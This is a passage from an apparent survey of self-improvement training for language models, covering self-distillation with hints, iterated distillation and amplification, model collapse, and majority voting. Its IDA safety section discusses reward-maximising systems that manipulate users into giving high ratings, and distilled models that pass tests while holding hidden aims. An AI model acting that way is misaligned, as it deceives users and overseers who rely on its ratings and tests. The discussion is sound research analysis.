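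A small example shows how the teacher's probabilities improve on a single reward. Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, which is 14. The student writes the derivative as 3x + 2 instead of 6x + 2 and gets 8. If 4 of the 16 answers in the group were right, GRPO gives every token of this answer the same weight of −0.58, including the tokens that were fine, while the teacher's probabilities distinguish those tokens from the wrong ones.

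| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" in "3x" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "x" in "3x" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "8" at the end | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Hübotter and colleagues show that training with the reverse KL as the loss is a policy gradient method in which this log ratio replaces the advantage. The teacher also gives probabilities for tokens the student didn't write, such as the "6" it should have written instead of the "3". In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the full probabilities solved 84.1% of the problems in a competition at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% when trained on the written tokens alone.

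The teacher in the table works well because it gives "8" a high probability as the sum of 3·2 and 2, even though its context includes a solution that ends in 14. If it instead gave "8" a probability of only 0.1 and "14" most of the rest, the log ratio for "8" would be −2.25, and the student would learn to write 3·2 + 2 = 14.

### When a hint makes a better teacher

The ideal hint would simply be that the answer in progress is going to be right. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of a right answer if the model writes token a next and then carries on by itself, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the model's own choices. By Bayes' rule, a model with this hint would choose its next token with probability

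q(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

which is once more Ghosh and colleagues' operator. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, prove that if a policy moves a fraction η of the way towards q in one state, its value there rises by

η · Var(Q) / V,

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q over the policy's choices. In the three-move example from earlier sections, Var(Q) is 0.050 and V is 0.36, so a full step adds 0.14. If all continuations are equally promising, the variance is zero and there is nothing to learn in that state.

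A real hint is a piece of text, and the model may react to it in many ways. Tan and Hong therefore subtract an error term, the difference in value between the actual teacher's choices and the ideal ones. In the example, the guarantee no longer holds once this error exceeds 0.14.

A second danger is that the teacher scores better than the student by using information the student doesn't have. Suppose a player has to say whether a face-down card is red or black. A right answer earns 1 point, and looking at the card first loses 0.1 points. A player who always looks earns 0.9. A teacher who already knows the colour never looks and earns 1. A student that copies this teacher also stops looking, so it has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. Training on the student's own positions doesn't help, because the teacher doesn't look in those positions either. Similarly, a language model with the solution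 in its prompt gains nothing by checking its work.

Copying works when the student can find the reason for the better step in the problem itself, such as the "6" in the derivative. It also works for facts that stay the same, such as which regions an earthquake hit, because the student can memorise them and use them later even though it can't deduce them.

The hint also has to bring something new. If a model's predictions obeyed the rules of probability exactly, then averaging its hinted predictions over the hints it expects would give back its unhinted prediction:

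Σ π(c|s) · π(a|s, c) = π(a|s).

Such a model would learn nothing on average from hints drawn from its own unchecked guesses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar limit in a simplified model of Shenfeld and colleagues' method. If the demonstration does not influence the teacher, the teacher is only a moving average of the student.

Shenfeld and colleagues say a good teacher should score about as well as the best policy for the task and, among the policies that do, be close to the current student. They tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that asks for the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. The researchers also read 50 of its reasoning texts and judged them all valid. The model given a demonstration had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original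 model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demonstration contains a correct call. Neither condition tests whether the student could make the teacher's choices without the hint, and the card player's teacher would easily meet the first. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method also treats the hinted teacher as the complete target, when it may reliably show only which direction to move the student.

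### Solutions as hints

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They trained the models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and compared the method with direct imitation of the same solutions and with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over 12 answers per problem on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

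| Parameters | Before training | Imitation | GRPO, peak | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smallest model gained clearly. For the other two, self-distillation's best score was less than a point above GRPO's, and its score at step 100 was below GRPO's. Each of the three competitions has 30 problems, so solving one more would raise the average by 1.1 points. However, self-distillation used far less compute. It generated one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 each. More than half of GRPO's batches also soon gave no training signal, because all the answers in a group had the same reward.

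Direct imitation made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the concise style of the solutions, from which the models learned to reason less at test time.

Training for more than 100 steps could make performance collapse. One source of instability was that the teacher and student disagreed most about words such as "wait", "so" and "maybe". In the smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 on such words and 0.14 on mathematical ones. The researchers therefore capped how much each possible token can contribute to the loss, which made training more stable.

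Past a certain distance, the capped loss falls as the student moves further from its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. A student that matches it has a loss of zero. If the student instead gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, they contribute 0.80 and −0.29 to the loss before capping. In Tan and Hong's formula, a cap of 0.05 lowers the first contribution to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, so the total is −0.24, lower than for a perfect match. This side effect of the cap may contribute to the collapse in long runs, although an uncapped loss did worse.

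### Error messages and demonstrations as hints

Hübotter and colleagues use the feedback on an attempt as the extra information. In one example, the student has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model's predictions differ from its earlier answer at only a few tokens, where the mistake is. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the teacher's prompt includes that answer as a sample solution; otherwise it includes the error message or the failed test.

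On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. Larger models gained more, as one would expect if weak models can't interpret their own error messages.

With this method, a model can also learn from a question it has not yet solved. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on one programming question at a time, choosing questions on which the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. The model in training needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success.

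In a second set of experiments, on science questions and tool use, the only feedback was whether an answer was right, so the hints were the model's own successful answers. Averaged over five tasks and two models, accuracy was about 70% with self-distillation and 67% with GRPO. Nearly all of this lead comes from chemistry, where one model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, reached 80.0% with self-distillation and 56.7% with GRPO. On the other four tasks, self-distillation averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%, and GRPO was better at biology with both models.

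Shenfeld and colleagues instead wanted to teach a model something new without making it forget what it could already do. They compared self-distillation with direct imitation of expert demonstrations. They trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, and separately on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. Models trained by self-distillation learned the new material better and forgot less than models trained by imitation. When a single model learned three skills in a row through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, while a model trained by imitation got worse at each skill as soon as training on the next one began.

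This result fits the earlier discussion of distribution shift, because the student trains on its own text and the hinted teacher stays fairly close to it. It is less clear which loss to use. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory implies using the reverse KL, but the forward KL worked best in practice. In Zhao and colleagues' test on AIME 2025, the forward KL raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%.

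### Training without the reference solution

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the teacher saw the solution and also ran in a different mode from the student. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning with checks and corrections before they answer, and a direct mode without it. The student wrote its training answers in direct mode, the teacher scored them in thinking mode, and the final tests used thinking mode. A gain could therefore come from the solution, the teacher's mode, or both.

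In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six hints for each, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning text averaging about 4,900 tokens. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with each kind of hint, and also with a thinking-mode teacher that saw no hint. The table gives gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The first column covers held-out problems from the collection after 100 steps, and the second averages the three competitions after 50 steps.

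| Teacher's hint | Held-out problems | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Answer to another problem | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Correct answer | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| Complete reasoning | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Much of the gain occurs without any hint. The polished solution adds 1.3 points on the held-out problems, but this advantage is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of hint. The model improved most on problems it had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two modes share parameters, so thinking-mode scores on direct answers make the model's existing reasoning easier to access.

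Hints mattered more in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 steps, training with complete reasoning as the hint scored 2.0 points higher than training without a hint. By step 100, the model was worse than it had been before training, whichever hint the researchers used, though complete reasoning did the least damage. In two further runs with Qwen3-1.7B, hints that solved the wrong problem lowered accuracy by about two points compared with hints that solved the right one, so the content of a hint has some effect.

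Two other teams found that showing the teacher the wrong solution can even work better than showing it the correct one. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was not a hint. With Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student, each in direct mode, average accuracy on the three competitions rose from 20.4% to 31.1% with the correct solution and to 41.4% with the unrelated one. They then varied the text in the teacher's prompt for Qwen3-4B.

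| In the teacher's prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 18.7% |
| Correct solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The example 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Correct answer without the steps | 15.3% |
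| Problem only | 0.8% |

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial piece of worked mathematics changes how the teacher writes, whether or not it reveals the answer. But accuracy in the last row fell almost to zero, which is odd. As Zhang and colleagues note, a teacher with the same prompt, mode and parameters as the student would start with a loss of zero, so training should leave the student unchanged. Perhaps small differences between the two prompts grew under the capped loss, in which case the other rows may also partly reflect the loss. Each row also comes from a single training run.

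Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it in direct mode. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when a direct-mode teacher saw the correct solution, and to 67.6% when the teacher saw the solution to another problem. With a thinking-mode teacher, the student reached 59.4% when the teacher saw the solution and 60.3% when it did not. The results varied with the model and the subject. The correct solution helped the 4-billion-parameter model on all three mathematics competitions, but removing it improved the smallest model's scores on all three science tests.

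They also split the gap between teacher and student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S),

where T is the teacher with the solution, N the teacher without it and S the student. The first part is what the solution adds, and the second is the difference in mode. With a thinking-mode teacher, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part. This looks like a recovery of the thinking mode's habits, but Shrestha and Tessier found much the same pattern when they computed both parts from unrelated problems, so it doesn't prove what caused the gains.

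They cap the loss at 0.0000001, so their direct-mode results need particular caution. If their loss has the form that Tan and Hong give, this cap leaves the student almost no reward for raising the probability of tokens that the teacher favours. The loss would still reward it for raising the probability of tokens that it already favours more than the teacher does. The student would then move away from its teacher, and its score would be weak evidence of how useful the teacher's hint was. In two of the three model sizes, the student's change was either unrelated to the direction of the hint or opposed to it.

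Of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues' are the most reliable because the main comparisons were repeated over several runs. Their results suggest that running the teacher in thinking mode helps, and that also giving it a good solution adds a smaller benefit.

### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

The kind of answer the student wrote during training mattered more than the hint. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write long thinking-mode answers instead of short direct ones, all three hints they tried lowered its performance instead of raising it. The same happened in SmolLM3-3B with complete reasoning. The teacher, the hints and the tests were unchanged. However, the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each long answer, so the reasoning mode is not the only possible cause.

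Shrestha and Tessier describe earlier findings of the same kind. Kaur and colleagues reported that self-distillation can harm thinking models by suppressing verification and self-correction. Kim and colleagues reported that a detailed hint can suppress expressions of uncertainty and worsen performance on unfamiliar problems. In both cases, the student imitates a teacher that has less need to check its work because it has extra information, so the student learns to skip checks it still needs.

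Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation, with mixed results. Every hint lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", but this also happened in direct answers, where training helped. When they left these words out of the loss in direct-mode training, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. Another measurement may come closer to the cause. Compared with the student's own probabilities, a teacher with the complete reasoning favoured correct answers over incorrect ones in direct mode, but favoured incorrect answers in thinking mode.

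Shrestha and Tessier list several proposed remedies.

- Han and colleagues adjust how much of the solution the teacher sees.
- Ke and colleagues give less weight to positions where the probabilities are spread over many tokens.
- Ziqi Zhao and colleagues, a different team from that of *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, train only around errors they have identified in the student's answer.
- Shen and colleagues try to remove the part of the teacher's signal that depends on the particular solution.

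Each of these assumes that the correct solution causes the damage. Ichihara and colleagues also saw performance deteriorate in long training runs that used unrelated solutions, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation.

Stopping training early may improve accuracy as much as changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues tried spreading the loss over more of each long answer. When they compared all versions at step 25, accuracy differed by less than one point. The gain had seemed to be about four points when they compared the new versions at step 25 with the old one at step 50.

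### Where the hints come from

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a more powerful language model generated the solutions. They served as reference answers rather than demonstrations, but some of the stronger model's knowledge can still reach the student through the teacher's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues use expert demonstrations and Wikipedia articles. Hübotter and colleagues get error messages by running the student's program, although people wrote the problems and the tests.

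Tan and Hong take the hint from the model's own answers. For each problem, the student writes a group of answers, and a program checks them against the known result. The teacher then sees the shortest correct answer and scores the beginning of the longest wrong one. They add the resulting loss to GRPO with a weight proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers in the group. That expression equals 1 when half of the answers are right, 0.36 when a tenth are, and 0 when all or none are.

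This improved on GRPO for all three Qwen3 sizes and in all three competitions. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6%, 1.6 points more than GRPO and 0.8 more than self-distillation with outside solutions. For the two smaller models, outside solutions worked better overall, perhaps because a weaker model's correct answers are less reliable guides. The model writes its own hints, but the method still needs known answers to identify the correct ones.

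In pi-Play, the agent constructs its own tasks, and the extra information is its knowledge of how it constructed them. For example, it might combine two facts into a question and keep a note of them. With the note in its prompt, the agent acts as the teacher and can comment on the attempts of the student, which is the same agent without the note and has to find the facts again.

Among these methods, pi-Play comes closest to learning without human demonstrations, because neither a person nor a stronger model has to write a solution. It still starts from a language model pretrained on human text. The note is also only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. If one of the two facts is false, the teacher will steer the student towards a wrong answer, and the agent needs some outside check to detect the error.

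## Many copies of the agent as the teacher

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a relative of expert iteration called iterated distillation and amplification. It is meant for the many questions whose answers can't be checked against the result of a Go game or a known mathematical answer. One example is a city's choice between two designs for its transit system. Nobody can take in every detail of either design, and data on how well they work would take ten years to collect. In Christiano's method, a person splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The next model is trained to give the combined answer directly.

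Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, run four processes at the same time.

1. The person answers questions with the help of several copies of the model, and the program records every sub-question and answer.
2. A second network learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
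3. This imitator takes over the person's role and, with copies of the model, answers many more questions.
4. The model trains to predict these answers from the questions alone.

The imitator saves the person's time, and it needs fewer examples than the model because it only has to split questions and combine answers. The person still has to supply new records throughout training because the model's answers keep changing and the imitator must learn to use them.

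### One question through two rounds

Eight guests sit in numbered seats, and every hour they all move according to a fixed list: seat 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 1, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 to 2. After four hours, where is the guest who started in seat 1?

The overseer can look up single moves and knows that four moves are the same as two moves made twice. The model starts out answering at random, so its copies can't help her yet.

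In the first round, she answers only questions about two moves. She looks up that seat 1 leads to seat 4 and that seat 4 leads to seat 6, so the answer for seat 1 is seat 6. The model trains on many answers like this until it can name the seat after two moves without first working out the seat in between.

In the second round, she asks about four moves from seat 1. One copy of the model outputs 6 for two moves from seat 1, and another outputs 3 for two moves from seat 6. The answer for all four moves is therefore 3, and the model trains to give it directly.

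Each further round doubles the number of moves the model can handle, so five rounds are enough for any number up to 63, with one extra look-up whenever the number is odd. A question about 32 moves takes the overseer one split with a trained model, instead of the 31 she would need without one. If all goes well, the model approximates a team of overseers that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

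Errors can grow in the same way. Suppose the model learns 99% of its targets correctly, and any wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. Its answers are then right 99% of the time for two moves, 97% for four, 93% for eight, 86% for 16 and 73% for 32.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano made the comparison himself in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he first posted in October 2017.

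| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated distillation and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Student | network that predicts moves and the winner | model that answers directly |
| What makes the teacher stronger | tree search | a person who consults copies of the model |
| What the student learns | the search's choices and the game's result | the combined answer |
| Where the steps end | the end of the game | questions the person can answer alone |
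| What counts as right | winning under the rules | the person's judgement |

The last row shows the most important difference. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, pointed out that someone eventually wins every game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Even a simulated game full of bad moves has a winner. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for his experiments.

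### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks, including a larger version of the seating problem. They used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The table shows a slightly simplified version of how the algorithm splits each kind of question, and how many times the researchers called it during training.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls |
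|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k moves? | two halves, one after the other | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
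| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | find the first point on the path, then ask from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries that match a pattern add up to? | fill in the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. The loop learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers to whole questions, and needed at most slightly more training steps. Each question in the loop took about twice as much computation, because the program had to produce the training answer first.

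Accuracy fell as questions needed more levels of splitting, since the teacher needs several correct answers from the level below to get one right. Christiano and colleagues describe the drop from one level to the next as slight, so errors grew much less than they could have. The copies inside the teacher used a moving average of the model's recent parameters to keep training stable.

The experiments show that such a loop can learn without a reward or a game result. But the algorithm always split the questions correctly and got true answers when it looked up single facts, so what the researchers supplied already determined the right answer to every question. The researchers also chose training questions that included every sub-question the algorithm might ask. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether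 a network could learn to imitate how people do it.

### Related work with language models

Two papers from 2026 use parts of this scheme with language models, but neither tests the whole loop. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to break a question into sub-questions without solving them. A second model then receives the original question and the sub-questions. The sub-questions work like the hints in the previous section, because one model still solves the whole problem instead of separate copies solving one part each.

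*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes its training as "Distillation and Amplification", but its teacher is a larger outside model from DeepSeek. That teacher worked through multi-step computer tasks to produce 5 million training examples. The student also learned to correct failed attempts using a critique. Improving the student doesn't improve this teacher, so the method is closer to compression than to expert iteration.

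### The argument for keeping the overseer's aims

Christiano's main interest was safety. A program that maximises a reward may learn to exploit a badly chosen one, for instance by manipulating users into giving high ratings. He hoped that a model could become very capable while still trying to do what its overseer wants. The argument works by induction. Suppose the first model is weak but shares the overseer's aims, and that three things hold in every round:

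1. The overseer with several copies of the model is more capable than one copy alone.
2. This combined system has the same aims as its members.
3. The next model learns the system's abilities without losing its aims or picking up others.

Then every later model is more capable than the one before and still has the overseer's aims.

AlphaGo Zero is evidence only for the gain in ability. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people measure a Go program's success on a single scale and often don't distinguish its ability from its aims. The 2018 experiments have the same limitation because they measured only the accuracy of the answers.

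Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned all three premises in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

### Can people split hard problems?

Yudkowsky imagines assistants who each work for one day and then stop. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He doubts that any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, unless they blindly carry out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands.

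Christiano thought people could learn to split even this kind of task into tiny pieces and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether these had appeared and was told "I think not", and that progress had been much slower than hoped.

In the discussion under the post, one reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist with a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, because ten minutes is too short to absorb what the others have found. Christiano answered that a group can also divide up an idea, with different people keeping track of different conditions a theory must meet. He conceded that some skills exist only as habits in one person's brain. A group can't divide up such a skill and would have to relearn it from scratch.

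Christiano and colleagues point out that the team doesn't have to be efficient. If a team of ten copies does only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from it. This is enough for one round, but the gains may shrink in later rounds. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to start where the first one stopped won't get past that limit if no game result ever shows which moves were good. Christiano agrees that his method can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he believes such a person would eventually reach good enough answers.

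He was less confident about finding a way to do this in practice. In *Capability amplification* (2019), he calls it less tractable than the other research problems he had described.

### Does a team share its members' aims?

For the second premise, Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the man could not use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning assistants might carry out a harmful plan if each sees only a small part of it.

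Christiano accepts that this can happen. He claims that harmful aims come from particular pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the most approval, and doesn't claim that a system with good parts must be good. His goal is to combine the copies in ways that improve their abilities without creating such pressures. A critic in the comments replied that such pressures exist even among ordinary people who work for others. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal, not claimed to have reached it. The second premise is therefore a condition that the system's designer would have to meet, and the argument gives no general reason to expect that it holds.

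### Does imitation copy the aims?

The third premise is about distillation. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to test whether it solves them, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Similarly, a model trained to give the teacher's answers could pass every test and still have aims that the teacher lacks.

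A perfect copy of a person would avoid this problem, because it would have exactly the person's properties. But Yudkowsky argues that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Imitating a historical Go master so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference would take more skill than beating him. A system that could copy people this well would already be very powerful, and someone would have to make it safe first. A copy that only has to seem human to human judges could have any fault that people can't detect.

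Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and doesn't rely on it. He wants the stronger combined system to inspect the weaker model, including its internal workings, and to search for situations where it would behave badly. He calls both tasks hard, and says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. An earlier idea was to train a huge number of imitators and discard those that made bad predictions. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the method a million times slower, and by then Christiano had become pessimistic about it too.

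Yudkowsky returned to imperfect copying in a comment on *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views. Yudkowsky argues that trained networks behave as intended on typical inputs but have odd flaws on others, and that a system that searches hard for good solutions will produce atypical inputs. The flaws could also build up from round to round. If each round had a 1% chance of losing something important, and nothing restored it, the chance of a loss within 50 rounds would be about 40%.

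Christiano replied that training should use the inputs the system produces and continue as those inputs change. The model also doesn't have to match its teacher exactly. It can make many ordinary mistakes as long as it stays far from irreversible ones. A low average error doesn't guarantee even this weaker requirement, just as a network that rarely blunders at Go can still lose most of its games.

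Christiano's replies make the third premise depend less on imitation and more on inspecting each new model. Neither the 2018 experiments nor the two language model papers test that inspection. In the same exchange, Christiano said he thought there was more than a one in three chance that methods for preserving a system's aims would continue to work as AI grew more powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they would not.

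### Where human demonstrations enter

Iterated distillation and amplification needs demonstrations from the start. At first the copies are useless, so the model learns from simple answers that a person worked out alone. Later, it learns from records of how the person splits questions and combines the answers. The person doesn't have to demonstrate a solution to the whole problem, so the method might solve problems that nobody can solve alone.

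The demonstrations also have to convey what a good answer is, whereas in Go the rules define this. When the overseer compares the two transit systems, she decides how much extra cost a shorter journey justifies, and the model can learn this only from her choices. In the 2018 experiments, the hand-written algorithm produced the demonstrations, so no network had to learn such a judgement.

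## Loops in which the agent is its own judge

A Go program learns who won from the rules of the game, and a model that practises mathematics can compare its answer with a known one. In Christiano's scheme, a person decides what a good answer is. All these standards come from outside the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for trying to do without them. Known answers are expensive to collect, and once models match or surpass the experts in a field, people may no longer be able to supply reliable ones. Can a model still improve if it has to judge its own answers?

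### Copying with no judge at all

Without a judge, the loop has no improvement step, because the next model trains to reproduce all of the current model's answers, good and bad. Even a perfect student would only be an exact copy of the old model, as the section on distillation explained.

Real students learn from a finite sample, which makes things worse. Suppose each round draws N answers, and the next model gives every answer the share it had in the sample. The variety of the answers can be measured by

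V = 1 − Σ q(a)²,

where q(a) is the model's probability for answer a. V is the probability that two answers drawn at random are different. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that a round multiplies V by 1 − 1/N on average. With N = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variety, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

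Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, no later model will produce it. If the rounds continue long enough, only one answer remains, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its original probability. A model that was right 60% of the time on some question therefore has a 60% chance of ending up always right and a 40% chance of ending up always wrong. Its expected accuracy is still 60%, but it now gives the same answer every time.

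### Model collapse

Model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024), which describes two stages. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors from finite samples, from networks that cannot represent the data exactly, and from training that doesn't find the best fit.

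In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a 64-token continuation of every passage, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process for several generations. They tested each model on real articles and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. The first model scored 34, down from 115 before training. Later generations, which were not trained on real articles, did worse by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each round included a random 10% of the original data, and the models deteriorated only slightly.

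Beam search probably contributed too, along with sampling noise. The models used it to write their continuations, and because it looks for likely text instead of drawing words at random, each round favoured common phrases from the start. The later models also sometimes wrote passages that the first model would practically never have produced, so they had picked up new errors as well as losing variety.

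### Keeping the old data

The first version of this experiment replaced the old text with new text each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if each round adds its text to everything collected so far. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting with a new network each round. When new stories replaced old ones, the error on test stories rose from round to round in every setting. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. Models also got worse when the researchers replaced the data but increased the amount each round, so the larger dataset was not the main reason that accumulating stories helped.

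The difference is easy to calculate for a linear model that fits noisy data. If every round replaces the data, each round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, and the squared error they add shrinks as 1/i². In the table, the error of the first fit is set to 1.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing amount | Keep everything |
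|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | unbounded | unbounded | 1.64 |

The last column is an upper bound. In practice, accumulation doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

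Fresh real data helps too, even if nobody can tell it apart from the model's own output. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a program that repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from all the data so far. If every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates converge to the true values. The share can also shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/log t after t rounds is enough, but one that falls like 1/t is not.

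However, convergence can be very slow. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error of the mean. If 90% is synthetic, the same recursion implies that the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the squared error. With no fresh data, the estimate of the mean settles on a wrong value, but its expected squared error never exceeds twice its initial value.

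Another remedy is to correct the model's output before training on it. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) does this for a model that generates human movements. A program based on a physics simulator provides an outside check by turning each movement into one that a body could perform. With this correction, the loop avoids collapse even when a large share of the data is synthetic.

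Text from a different model is a less reliable remedy, because that model may be training on the first one's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses such networks by following a small error from model to model. Suppose two models train on each other's text, and the first passes on at most 1.2 times the error it receives and the second at most 0.7 times. A full circuit multiplies the error by at most 0.84, so it dies out over repeated circuits. If the second factor were 0.9, the product would be 1.08, and the error would no longer be guaranteed to die out. Wei and colleagues also show that such an exchange makes the models more alike.

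All these remedies preserve what a model has learned from its original data. None of them makes right answers more common than they were in that data, so to improve the model, the loop also needs some way to favour right answers.

### Majority voting as the teacher

A vote can provide such a preference without any outside information. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right with probability p, and it votes three times independently. Using the standard formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for any number of votes, the majority is right with probability

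p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If the student learns to reproduce the result of the vote in a single attempt, this becomes the new p. The table repeats the process for three questions.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer favoured | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
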